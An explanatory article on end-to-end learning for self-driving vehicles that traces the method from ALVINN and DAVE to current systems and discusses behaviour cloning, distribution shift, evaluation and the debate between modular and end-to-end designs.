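# End-to-end learning for vehicle control: how it works and how it fails

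## What is end-to-end learning for vehicle control?

End-to-end learning for vehicle control is a way to build a self-driving system by training one function to turn raw sensor data, usually camera images, into driving commands. Engineers record a competent driver and adjust a neural network until its output for each recorded image is close to what the driver did, instead of writing rules for recognising lane markings or choosing a path. The method dates from the late 1980s, when a small network named ALVINN learned to steer a van. It came back in the 2000s with DAVE, the half-metre off-road truck that LeCun, Muller and colleagues describe in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*. Several companies now build road cars on the same idea, although their systems differ a good deal from those early ones, and the meaning of "end-to-end" has broadened to include them.

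### Modular and end-to-end designs

The older way to build a self-driving car is to chain together separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Software first locates the car, often using a detailed map. A perception module then detects other road users and the drivable area, and a prediction module forecasts where those road users will go over the next several seconds. A planning module uses these forecasts to choose a path, which a control module converts into steering, throttle and braking. Any module may contain a trained network, but engineers decide what each one passes to the next.

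A modular driving system can have many parts. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stanley, the car that won a 2005 driverless race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, ran about thirty modules in six layers. Dividing the system this way lets teams work in parallel, and when the car drives badly, an engineer can check the intermediate results for the module at fault. But an error in one module can cause errors in others. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

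A less obvious problem with modular systems is that their modules discard information. Perception software commonly reduces each moving object to a three-dimensional box, and later stages can't use anything the box omits. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. The car should slow down on a residential street, where a child may be running after the ball, but on a motorway braking hard may be more dangerous than hitting it. A modular system handles both situations only if engineers have programmed it to detect balls and to treat them differently on each type of road, and there are very many such cases to anticipate.

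An end-to-end system has no such list, so it can in principle use any pattern in the image that helps predict the right action, such as a hidden car's headlights reflecting off other objects at night. Whether a given network uses such a cue depends on its training data and can't be determined by reading the code.

### What goes in and what comes out

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the clearest modern example, DAVE-2, which engineers at the chip company NVIDIA built. When driving, DAVE-2 takes one image from a forward-facing camera and outputs one number, the curvature $1/r$, where $r$ is the radius in metres of the circle that the car should follow. A bend with a radius of 50 metres has a curvature of 0.02 per metre. The engineers used $1/r$ instead of $r$ because $r$ is infinite when the car goes straight ahead, and no network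 can output an infinite value, while $1/r$ is zero. Curvature is negative for left turns and positive for right turns. Unlike the angle of the steering wheel, it does not depend on the geometry of a particular car.

Current systems take more inputs. The policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an openly published training recipe, receives the current front-camera image, the one from a second earlier, and the car's speed. It can also receive points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. It produces a short path for the car to follow. In systems of this type, a separate controller, often conventional software, works out the steering and pedal commands that keep the car on the path. The amount of driving data has also grown, from the about 72 hours Bojarski and colleagues had collected by March 2016 to the about 1,800 hours KE:SAI trained on.

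### Learning by imitation

A *policy* is the function that chooses a driving action from what the vehicle observes. The *expert* is the human or program whose driving the policy should copy. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call it the reference policy. They also separate the true *state* of the world, written $s$, from the *observation* $\phi(s)$ that reaches the policy. The state includes everything relevant, such as the number of lanes and the position of every pedestrian, while the observation may be a single camera frame in which a parked lorry hides a pedestrian.

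*Imitation learning* is any method of learning a policy from an expert's actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead tries actions, and the training program receives a numerical reward that measures how well they turned out. Many developers combine the two. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common approach in which imitation produces a competent baseline and reinforcement learning then improves it on rare and dangerous cases.

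The simplest kind of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. The expert drives, a computer records pairs of observation and action, and a training program fits the policy $\pi$ to the recorded pairs by making this quantity, the loss, as small as it can:

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi(\phi(s_n)) - \pi^*(\phi(s_n)) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded pairs and $n$ indexes them. $\phi(s_n)$ is the $n$-th observation, $\pi(\phi(s_n))$ is the action the policy would take there, and $\pi^*(\phi(s_n))$ is the action the expert took. The double bars denote the size of the difference. If the action is a single number, such as a curvature, the expression is the squared difference averaged over all the pairs. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total.

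To reduce the loss, the training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights (its internal numbers) would affect the error, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Engineers call this calculation backpropagation because it runs backwards from the network's output to its input. It covers every layer, so steering errors also change the layers that detect edges and textures in the image. In a modular system whose parts are trained separately, steering errors are not used to train the pedestrian detector.

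The squared difference is known to work poorly when drivers act differently in the same situation. Suppose half of the recorded drivers bear left at a fork, with a curvature of −0.02, and half bear right, with +0.02, and nothing in the image shows which way each driver meant to go. The prediction with the smallest average squared difference is zero, which sends the car straight ahead where the road divides. KE:SAI encountered this problem when training without route points and replaced the squared difference with a generative method, related to those used in image generators, that can learn several possible paths and choose one. Giving the policy the intended route also removes much of this ambiguity.

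### A small example

Take three pairs from a recorded drive, with curvature per metre as the action. The numbers are invented.

| What the image shows | Human's action | Network's action | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Gentle right bend | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Sharper left bend | −0.020 | −0.014 | 0.000036 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 0.000012, which looks excellent as a score on recorded data. The mistake doesn't affect the next image in the recording, which the human's camera took from the middle of the lane.

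Suppose the network is now driving. The car enters the left bend at 10 metres per second, and for one second the network steers too gently, with a curvature 0.006 per metre too low. The car's sideways error grows to roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.006 \times 10^2 = 0.3$ metres, and it points about 3.4 degrees too far to the right. The camera's next image therefore shows the lane shifted to the left, with the outer edge of the road closer than it should be. Because the human driver kept to the middle of the lane throughout the recording, the training data has no example of this view or of how to steer back from it. The network may steer back anyway, since 30 centimetres is a small error, but the loss did not measure whether it would. If its next action is also wrong, the car moves even further from anything in the recordings, a process called compounding error.

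A *rollout* is a stretch of driving in which the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. An *open-loop test* runs the policy on recorded images, so its predictions have no effect on later input. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy drives on a road or in a simulator and has to handle the consequences of its actions.

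Bojarski and colleagues built a simple closed-loop simulator from recorded video. It gave the network a frame, used the network's steering command to calculate where the car would have gone, and warped the next frame to match the view from that position. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention, meaning a takeover by a human driver, and put the car back. The network's steering changed only the car's own position, and the other vehicles moved as they had in the recording.

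### Distribution shift

The view from 30 centimetres off-centre is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Zhang and Cho describe it by comparing $S^*$, the set of states that the expert's driving leads to, with $S^\pi$, the set that the policy's driving leads to. A good expert avoids the states that come before a crash, so $S^*$ is small, and the better the expert drives, the wider the gap between the two sets. All the training data come from $S^*$, but an imperfect policy sooner or later enters a state outside it, where its behaviour is unpredictable.

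Distribution shift can also arise without any mistake by the policy, because a car may meet conditions that nobody recorded, such as snow, a foreign road layout or an overturned lorry. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that early end-to-end systems handled rare events and new surroundings badly. This kind of shift needs a different remedy from drift, since recordings of a driver recovering from the edge of the lane do little for a policy that has never met an overturned lorry.

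### The case for the method, and the worry

When LeCun and colleagues built DAVE, the standard approach was to compute a map of distances from two camera images and steer by the map. They pointed out that such a map is hard to compute reliably among tall grass and bushes, and is "only a means to an end". They instead treated the whole step from images to steering as "a single indivisible task", which removed the need to design features, calibrate the cameras or tune parameters by hand.

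Bojarski and colleagues also argued that engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because people find them easy to interpret, and that a system that does well on these goals will not necessarily drive well. If training instead adjusts the whole system at once to reduce the final steering error, they argued, each part takes whatever form helps the driving. They had some evidence for this: the early layers of their network, trained only on human steering, came to respond to the outline of an unpaved road, although nobody had labelled road outlines. This shows that a network can learn useful features from steering data alone, but not that it drives better than a modular system. They predicted better performance but did not test a modular system on the same roads.

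The same design also makes errors hard to diagnose. Bojarski and colleagues acknowledge that their network has no clear boundary between the part that detects the lane and the part that steers. If a car with a modular system drifts out of its lane, an engineer can check the estimated lane position to learn whether the error was in detecting the lane or in steering. Their network produces no such estimate.

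Companies weigh both considerations. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company once used modules because they were so much easier to debug, but gave them up because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, argues that pure pixels-to-steering systems risk "black box failures". Its own cars have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has more experience of driverless operation than almost anyone, so its view carries some weight, but the interview includes no figures for the comparison, and Axios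 notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a head start.

### How the term widened

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe "end-to-end" as an "increasingly overloaded" term in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In its narrowest sense, it means mapping sensor data directly to control commands, as in DAVE-2. They adopt a broader definition, in which a system is end-to-end if training optimises the whole mapping from driving inputs to driving outputs, with the car's action or path as the final objective. The mapping can be a learned policy or a set of connected parts through which error signals can flow. The inputs may include maps, laser scans and route commands, and the system may keep intermediate results that a person can read.

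Their main example is UniAD, a research system from 2023. Like a modular system, it detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts how other road users will move, but its designers organised all these tasks around the quality of the final plan. Xu and colleagues call such systems "modular end-to-end", which would have been a contradiction under the older usage. According to Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, so a system with modules can still be trained end-to-end.

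Over the same period, the output changed from a steering command to a path. According to Guan and colleagues, a single command can convey little about the network's uncertainty and is hard to check. Software can test a path for collisions, road departures and discomfort before the car follows it, and Waymo's validation layer depends on having a path to test. However, the controller that follows the path also affects how the car behaves, and a good controller can hide weaknesses in the policy that produced the path.

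Waymo's system is also end-to-end under the wider definition. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which error signals flow through all the components during training, but which still produces explicit objects and road elements that engineers can inspect. When Waymo criticises "pure" end-to-end driving, it means the narrow kind. It is unclear how pure its rivals' systems are. Axios describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as building networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, but Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram of its model and could find no details of how it works.

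## How did the first neural network learn to keep a van on the road?

Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) as a doctoral project at Carnegie Mellon University. It drove the Navlab, a converted Chevy van with cameras, a laser range finder and computers on board. Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), mentions an earlier network that also learned driving from people, which Shepanski and Macy trained in 1987 for an arcade-style driving game. That network was given the positions of the other cars as data, while ALVINN had to steer a real vehicle from images.

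Pomerleau described the first version in *ALVINN*, a 1988 conference paper. The network took in a camera image and a range-finder image, and it had 29 hidden units, which sit between input and output and learn their roles in training. It drove the van at half a metre per second. A hand-programmed system at the same university had driven the same path at one metre per second, though on a much faster computer. When Pomerleau replaced the range data with a constant image showing no obstacles, the van drove no worse, and he later dropped the range input along with most of the hidden units.

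### The 1991 network

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes the best-known version of the network. A computer shrinks each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, which gives 960 numbers. Every pixel connects to each of 5 hidden units, and every hidden unit connects to each of 30 output units. That makes 4,950 connections, each with its own weight. The output units represent steering directions in order from sharp left to sharp right, with straight ahead in the middle.

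During training, the target for the output is a bell-shaped hill of activation centred on the correct direction:

$$x_i = e^{-d_i^2/10}$$

Here $x_i$ is the target for unit $i$, and $d_i$ is the distance, counted in units, between unit $i$ and the correct direction. The correct direction may fall between two units. Pomerleau chose the constant 10, which sets the width of the hill, by experiment. The formula gives these targets for eight neighbouring units:

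| Correct direction | Unit 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At unit 15 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Halfway between 15 and 16 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| At unit 16 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The targets change gradually as the correct steering direction changes. If training instead used targets with one unit on and the rest off, a slight shift of the road in the image would require that unit to switch fully off and its neighbour fully on. Networks have trouble learning such abrupt changes.

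To steer, the program finds the most active output unit and calculates the centre of mass of the activation around it, which is the average position of the nearby units weighted by their activation. If only units 17, 18 and 19 are active, at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, the centre of mass is 18.1, slightly to the right of unit 18. Because the result can fall between units, the van can steer more finely than thirty fixed directions would allow.

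Pomerleau also considered a single output whose value is the steering direction. He objected that one number can't represent two competing directions. If some features in the image suggest a sharp left and others a sharp right, they cancel out and the van goes straight. In his thesis he trained networks with each kind of output on the same 100 road images and compared their steering with a person's on 66 others. The average error in curvature was 0.0030 per metre with the hill, 0.0040 with one unit switched on, and 0.0047 with a single output. These networks had only four hidden units, and the larger DAVE-2 network later worked with a single output.

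### Synthetic roads

Pomerleau first trained the network on pictures drawn by a program, because he thought it too difficult to collect real images of enough roads in enough kinds of weather. The program had nearly 200 adjustable parameters for things like road width, curvature and shadows. Since it set the road's position in each picture, it could calculate the correct steering direction without a human driver. The network trained on 1,200 of these pictures, going through the whole set 30 to 40 times.

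The network then steered the van along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus, in sun, rain and snow, at up to 1.8 metres per second (about 4 miles per hour). But drawing the pictures took about six hours of computer time, and the network often did poorly where real roads differed from the drawn ones. For example, when the drawn roads were less curved than the test road, it could not cope with a sharp bend. Adding more curves would have fixed this case of distribution shift, but Pomerleau concluded that multi-lane and off-road driving would need impossibly complicated drawing programs.

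### Learning from a driver, and two problems

His next method, training "on the fly", used a person's driving instead, an approach called behaviour cloning. While the person drove the van, the network trained with the current camera image as input and the person's current steering direction as the target.

Pomerleau saw two problems with training the network on a person's driving, and both have lasted. First, a good driver never shows the network how to recover from mistakes, a point he had already made in the 1988 paper. Second, the network gradually forgets what it learned about curves during a long straight stretch, because one image after another calls for the same steering and each adjustment of the weights favours going straight.

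Pomerleau decided against teaching the network to recover by having the driver swerve. Someone would have to switch off the learning each time the van headed for the edge of the road and switch it on again for the return, or the network would learn to leave the road too. The driver would also have to swerve in many different settings, which would take time and be dangerous in traffic.

### Shifted images

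He created the missing views in software instead. The 1991 version repeats this cycle while the person drives:

1. The computer takes one camera frame, reduces it to 30 by 32 pixels, and notes the driver's steering direction.
2. It makes 14 copies, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appears to be up to 1.75 metres from its true position.
3. It corrects the steering direction for each copy.
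4. It puts the original and the copies into a buffer of 200 road scenes, in place of 15 old ones.
5. It runs backpropagation once over all 200 scenes and adjusts the weights.

To preserve perspective, the shift moves pixels near the bottom of the image, which show nearby ground, further than pixels near the top. The calculation assumes flat ground, which is accurate enough for ordinary hills and dips but not for obstacles that rise above the road.

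For the corrected steering direction, Pomerleau's thesis gives a rule called pure pursuit. It assumes that the driver is heading for a point in the middle of the road, a fixed distance $l$ ahead, and finds the arc that would take the van to the same point from its shifted position. The radius of that arc is

$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

where $d$ is how far to the side of the point the van would end up if it went straight ahead for the distance $l$. Take a straight road, a point 10 metres ahead and a copy shifted by half a metre. Then $r$ is about 100 metres, so the label changes from a curvature of zero to about 0.01 per metre, back towards the centre. For a shift of one metre the curvature is about 0.02. The driver never steered from either position. The lesson in recovery comes from geometry, and it is only as good as the assumption that the driver was aiming for the right place.

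The network could also learn something false from the copies. Shifting an image exposes a strip of ground that the camera did not capture, and the program has to fill it in. Pomerleau's first method smeared the painted line at the road's edge sideways. The length of the smear and the correct steering both depended on the size of the shift, so the network learned to steer by the smear. Real images have no smears, so it drove poorly. He then extended the lines along the direction of the road, which cut the steering error on 100 real test images by 37 per cent. Later systems used shifted images in other forms.

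### The buffer

The buffer mainly kept the network from forgetting what it had learned, because older scenes stayed in training after the van had passed them. If Pomerleau had discarded the oldest scenes first, a long right turn would have filled the buffer with right turns. He instead removed the 10 scenes on which the network had the lowest error, which were often straight road.

Under that rule, if the driver's attention lapses and the van briefly steers the wrong way, the network will have a high error on that scene, and the scene will stay in the buffer until the network has learned to copy the mistake. So the program removed the other five scenes at random, which ensured that a bad example would eventually be dropped. In his thesis, Pomerleau changed the rule again to keep left and right turns in balance.

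Training took about 50 cycles, or roughly five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour. It used only about 50 camera frames, one for every 11 metres or so of road, which made 750 training scenes including the copies. The trained network processed 25 images a second and steered the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the Navlab's top speed and more than twice the speed of any earlier autonomous system on it.

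### Testing the two remedies

For his thesis, Pomerleau also ran closed-loop tests and recorded the van's path. A tube dripped water from the rear axle, and he measured the distance between the wet trail and faint paint marks along the centre of the road.

He compared three networks at 4 miles per hour on 100 metres of a paved bicycle path. All three had trained on another part of the path, which ended in a long right turn. The network trained only on camera images soon drove off the right-hand side. The network also trained on shifted and rotated copies of those images stayed on the path, but averaged 28.9 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7. Adding the buffer reduced the average to 2.7 centimetres and the standard deviation to 14.8.

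This is good evidence that the two remedies work in combination, at least on one short path, but weaker evidence about recovery in particular. Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to learning too much from the final right turn. That is the forgetting problem, and the copies also help with it by adding variety. In another test, over 140 metres with fewer fallen leaves on the path, a network with both remedies kept the van an average of 6.9 centimetres from the centre, while the person who had trained it averaged 5.7. The path was only about 35 centimetres wider than the van.

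### What the hidden units detected

Because the network had so few hidden units, Pomerleau could draw the weights of each one as a picture and see which parts of the image it responded to. The units had learned to detect features that nobody had programmed. In networks for single-lane roads of constant width, a typical unit responded to a road-shaped region in a certain position. One was active when the road appeared on the left of the image, and it strengthened the outputs for a sharp left turn. When the training roads varied in width, each unit detected a single edge of the road instead, and the network needed units for both edges to work out the steering. On a highway, units detected the yellow line down the centre and the white line on the right.

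The networks would use anything that correlated with the driver's steering. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a network trained to drive one way along a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Because the road was hard to distinguish from its surroundings, the hidden units had developed only weak detectors for it and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left.

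### Where the drives ended

By 1991 ALVINN had driven on a dirt access road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, with a separate network for each. The runs covered up to half a mile and ended when the van reached the end of the road or a difficult intersection. A hand-programmed German system could already drive at 60 miles per hour on the autobahn by tracking the painted lines, but it was built for that kind of road. ALVINN could learn to drive on a new kind of road in minutes.

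At a fork, the network's output could have two peaks, one for each branch, and the steering often swung back and forth between them. Pomerleau later added a map program that chose the turns, and with it the van got through three intersections on a half-mile suburban route. He also gave the networks a way to estimate their own reliability.

The longest runs were on a four-lane highway, in a second vehicle that could reach 55 miles per hour. A network trained on two miles of the road drove for about four miles before the safety driver had to take over at a bridge, where a concrete barrier replaced the grass beside the road. The network had been steering partly by the size of the patch of grass in the corner of the image. Pomerleau then trained a network on images in which a program had added or recoloured patches, mostly towards the edges, so that such features no longer predicted the steering.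 That network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles, a record for an autonomous vehicle at the time, before a change in the road's width forced the safety driver to intervene.

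## How did a small truck learn to avoid obstacles off-road?

ALVINN followed roads, where a network can detect edges or painted lines. A truck crossing a cluttered backyard has no such lines to follow and must steer around obstacles. Yann LeCun of New York University (NYU) and engineers at Net-Scale Technologies, a New Jersey company, set out to make a truck learn this from a human driver's steering. They built and tested the truck, called DAVE (short for DARPA Autonomous Vehicle), for DARPA between September 2003 and June 2004. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the project's final report, puts the team at three to seven people and the hardware at about $30,000.

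### The truck and its driver

The team bought a radio-controlled monster truck about 50 centimetres long and changed its gears to slow it down. It usually drove at about 2 metres per second. Two cheap colour cameras sat 11 centimetres apart behind a clear plastic window, each with a field of view of about 100 degrees. The truck was too small to carry a powerful computer, so it sent video by radio to a PC up to about 50 metres away, and the PC sent back steering and throttle commands.

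To record training data, the operator sat at the PC wearing video goggles that showed the picture from one camera, and steered with a joystick. LeCun and colleagues required the operator to drive consistently, going straight whenever no obstacle was close. Near an obstacle, the operator tried to begin each turn at about the same distance from it and to turn by about the same amount. The team cut out by hand the parts where the operator turned only to get the truck into position for a run.

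Inconsistent turns would have given similar images different steering labels. A network trained to minimize squared differences averages those labels, just as it would average left and right turns at a fork in the road. The rules did not specify which side of an obstacle to pass on, so some conflicting examples remained.

The team drove in parks, playgrounds, suburban gardens and construction areas, in different weather and at different times of day. The final collection had about 1,500 clips, which averaged less than six seconds and totalled about two hours and twenty minutes. The team used 95,000 pairs of left and right frames for training and 32,000 for testing. The test pairs came from different clips than the training pairs, and often from different places. Radio noise had damaged about 5 per cent of the frames. The team left these in both sets because the truck would also receive damaged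 frames when driving itself.

An earlier collection of about 225,000 frames was larger but of lower quality. A network trained on it agreed with the operator on 42.3 per cent of test frames. The team then improved the radio link and the truck's mechanics, and the operator became more skilled. A network of the same design trained on the new recordings reached 64.2 per cent. Starting from the old network's weights instead of random ones gave no further gain. The team probably tested each network on frames from its own collection, so cleaner test images may explain part of the improvement.

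### The network

Each pair of images gave DAVE's network 51,852 input values, compared with 960 for ALVINN. If every input were connected to each of five hidden units, as in ALVINN, the first layer alone would need about 259,000 weights. A network with many weights needs many training examples to avoid memorising them.

DAVE therefore used a *convolutional network*, which applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. The result is a grid of numbers called a feature map, which records how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each place. The value at row $i$ and column $j$ of a map is

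$$y_{ij} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{cuv}\,x_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}\Big)$$

Here $x$ holds the input values, $c$ indexes the input planes (for example, the brightness plane of the left image), and $u$ and $v$ run over the rows and columns of the filter. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps the result within limits. The weights do not depend on $i$ or $j$, so a filter that has learned to detect the foot of a tree on the left of the image can also detect one on the right. In an example from Net-Scale Technologies, a 3 by 3 filter applied across a 14 by 14 image makes 1,296 connections but has only 9 weights.

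The network had six layers:

| Layer | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two colour images, three planes each | 6 planes of 149 × 58 |
| 1 | 3 × 3 filters | 6 maps of 147 × 56 |
| 2 | Averages over blocks 3 wide and 4 high | 6 maps of 49 × 14 |
| 3 | Filters 5 wide and 3 high | 24 maps of 45 × 12 |
| 4 | Averages over blocks 5 wide and 3 high | 24 maps of 9 × 4 |
| 5 | Filters as large as the maps themselves | A list of single values |
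| 6 | Weighted sums of those values | 2 outputs, left and right |

In the first layer, one map used only the left image and one used only the right. The other four combined both images, so their filters could compare where an object appeared in each. A near object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. For DAVE's cameras, the calculated shift is roughly four pixels at 2 metres and less than one pixel at 10 metres. To preserve these small sideways shifts, the team reduced the camera images to a quarter of their height but only half their width.

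The averaging layers discard fine detail, which makes the result less sensitive to small changes in an object's position or shape. The fifth layer combines evidence from the whole scene and holds most of the weights. Net-Scale Technologies lists 1,920 filters in that layer with 36 weights each, or 69,120 of the network's 71,886 adjustable numbers. LeCun and colleagues list 2,400 filters, but those would need 86,400 weights, more than either source gives for the whole network.

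A large value on the first output meant steer left, and a large value on the second meant steer right. The network worked on one pair of images at a time, because several frames in a row would have let it copy the turn the driver was already making. Training took about four days. The trained network processed each pair in about 60 milliseconds, and the whole system updated the steering ten times a second.

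### The score on recorded images

To score the network, the team sorted steering angles into left, straight and right, and counted how often the network's angle and the operator's fell into different classes. This happened on 25.1 per cent of the training frames and 35.8 per cent of the test frames.

LeCun and colleagues warn that the 35.8 per cent error rate counts disagreements with the operator, not crashes. If the operator went left around a tree and the network chose right, every frame of the manoeuvre might count as an error, although both routes were safe. Turning slightly earlier or later than the operator also produced errors. The team had chosen the boundaries between the three classes somewhat arbitrarily, so two nearly equal angles could fall into different classes. The researchers used the score only to compare networks.

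These objections are sound, but they don't show that the truck drove well. Some of the errors could have been serious, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the harmless ones. The score also depends on how many test frames called for driving straight, since a network that never turned would get all of those right.

LeCun and colleagues also plotted the network's steering against the operator's for 8,000 test frames and concluded that the truck would have avoided nearly all the obstacles. This was still an open-loop test. They wrote that actual runs were the best measure of performance, and they provided videos of those runs.

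In one video listed on NYU's project page, the truck drives through a cluttered backyard past a car and a mechanical digger, then finds a narrow gap beside a trailer. In others it steers around people's legs and copes with very noisy images. Net-Scale Technologies says the truck once drove between obstacles along a path that a human driver could not repeat in several attempts. The clips are good evidence that the network could avoid many kinds of obstacle in places it had not trained on. They can't show how often it failed, because nobody counted the failures in a fixed set of runs.

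### One camera or two

The team also tested how much the network relied on depth. They trained a second network of the same size, but fed it the same camera's image twice, which removed any difference between the left and right views. A third network received one camera's image and the difference between the two. After fifteen passes through the training data, the scores on the test set were:

| Input | Agreement with the operator |
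|---|---|
| Two cameras | 64.1% |
| One camera and the difference between the two | 63.6% |
| One camera, fed in twice | 62.7% |

The one-camera network did almost as well, so most of what predicted the operator's steering was visible in a single image. This is less surprising because the operator had also driven using one camera. The order of the three scores is consistent with depth helping a little, but the gap of 1.4 percentage points could be partly chance, because the test frames came from only a few hundred clips and neighbouring frames in a clip look much alike.

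Informal indoor trials, in which the team placed objects in front of the truck, gave better evidence that the two-camera network used depth. The two networks usually behaved alike, but the team was able to set up situations where only the two-camera network avoided the obstacle. Net-Scale Technologies concludes that a network could avoid obstacles without depth in places like those in the training data, but cautions that this may not hold where obstacles blend into the background.

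### Letting the network drive

In January 2004 the team collected new training data while the network itself was driving. This addresses a weakness of behaviour cloning, because the recordings include situations caused by the network's own mistakes.

The team originally had a more ambitious plan, which they called reinforcement learning. They fitted the truck with two sonar distance sensors, tilt sensors and a compass. A collision or a rollover would show that the truck had steered badly, but only several frames after the mistake, which was too late. So they gave the network 40 outputs that predicted the steering, throttle and sensor readings at each of the next four time steps, about half a second in all. A simple program could then choose the steering with the best predicted outcome.

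For each run, the supervisor placed the truck facing some obstacles and let the network drive, overriding it only when the truck was clearly heading for one. The report is inconsistent about what an override did. According to its description of the data collection, the supervisor took control, but in its account of the first experiment, the human's steering was recorded without moving the truck. Three days of driving produced 349 clips with about 24,000 frames.

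In the first experiment, the team kept the earlier network's weights in every layer except the last and retrained it on the new recordings. On the test drive, the truck steered by the network's prediction of the human's next steering angle, so it was still imitating a person rather than choosing actions by their predicted results. It drove straight ahead and almost never turned to avoid anything.

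The team attributed this to the supervisor letting the network run on its own most of the time, so that only a few frames contained a correction. If, for illustration, 95 frames in 100 were labelled "straight" and the other 5 "sharp turn", a network that always went straight would match 95 per cent of the labels but hit every obstacle that called for a turn. Pomerleau had met a related problem on long straight roads, where ALVINN gradually lost its ability to take curves.

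For the second experiment, the team trained the network to predict when the human would interfere, and gave significant weight only to frames in which the human had interfered and the sensor data had arrived intact. This prediction resembles the learned monitor in SafeDAgger, a method published twelve years later. The retrained network drove better than the one in the first experiment but worse than the network trained on ordinary human driving.

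This is weak evidence against learning from interventions. The new data amounted to about a ninth of the original collection, and most of its frames had little effect in the second experiment. Sensor readings and video frames were also dropping out, and the camera lenses had scratched the plastic window, leaving a blurred spot in the middle of every image. The team fixed the window and improved the antennas, but snow then kept them from collecting new data. Net-Scale Technologies declined to conclude that the method does not work.

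### Twenty metres between crashes

LeCun and colleagues credit the finished truck, DAVE, with "an excellent ability to detect obstacles" and name robustness to very varied surroundings as its main advantage. But eleven years later, in the paper on NVIDIA's road car, DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues put DAVE's average distance between crashes at about 20 metres in complex environments, which is one crash every ten seconds at 2 metres per second. They judged DAVE too unreliable to fully replace modular systems off-road.

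Bojarski and colleagues don't describe the runs behind the figure or say what they mean by a complex environment. But they were in a position to know, since two of them, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, had worked on DAVE, and a third, Larry Jackel, had been a programme manager at DARPA.

The two accounts can both be true. If a yard has an obstacle every 2 metres and the truck avoids nine out of ten, it will travel 20 metres between crashes on average. Most clips of a few seconds would then show successful driving, and a plot of recorded frames would contain few obvious misses. But a truck that crashes about every ten seconds is not usable without supervision.

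Drift may have added to the problem. The operator always began to turn at about the same distance from an obstacle, so a truck that turned late would get closer to the obstacle than in most of its training images. LeCun and colleagues don't mention using anything like the shifted images that Pomerleau had used to teach ALVINN to recover from steering errors.

### What DARPA did next

DAVE was a trial run for a larger DARPA programme, Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), and its success contributed to the decision to launch LAGR in December 2004. *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007) explains why LAGR was needed. Off-road robots of the time usually built a three-dimensional map with lasers or stereo cameras and applied hand-written rules to decide where they could drive. These robots repeated the same errors.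 They could typically see only about 25 feet ahead, according to Scientific American, and often drove into dead ends.

DARPA gave each of eight teams two identical robots weighing about 100 kilograms. Every month the teams sent in their software, and government staff ran it on a course of about 100 metres that the teams had not seen. The robot had to reach a given GPS position as fast as possible. Because some courses were harder than others, DARPA divided each team's speed by that of a standard modular program on the same course. At the end of the first phase, all eight teams' programs were 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast as the standard one. The trials were a much stronger test than DAVE had faced, because the ground was unfamiliar, the vehicles were identical and the standard for comparison was fixed.

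Net-Scale Technologies and NYU entered the LAGR programme as one team. Their first system, which NYU dates to February to July 2006, computed distances from stereo images, built a map and planned a path through it, an approach that DAVE had been designed to avoid. The system learned only the map, which it kept from one run to the next. In March 2006 it was the fastest in the programme.

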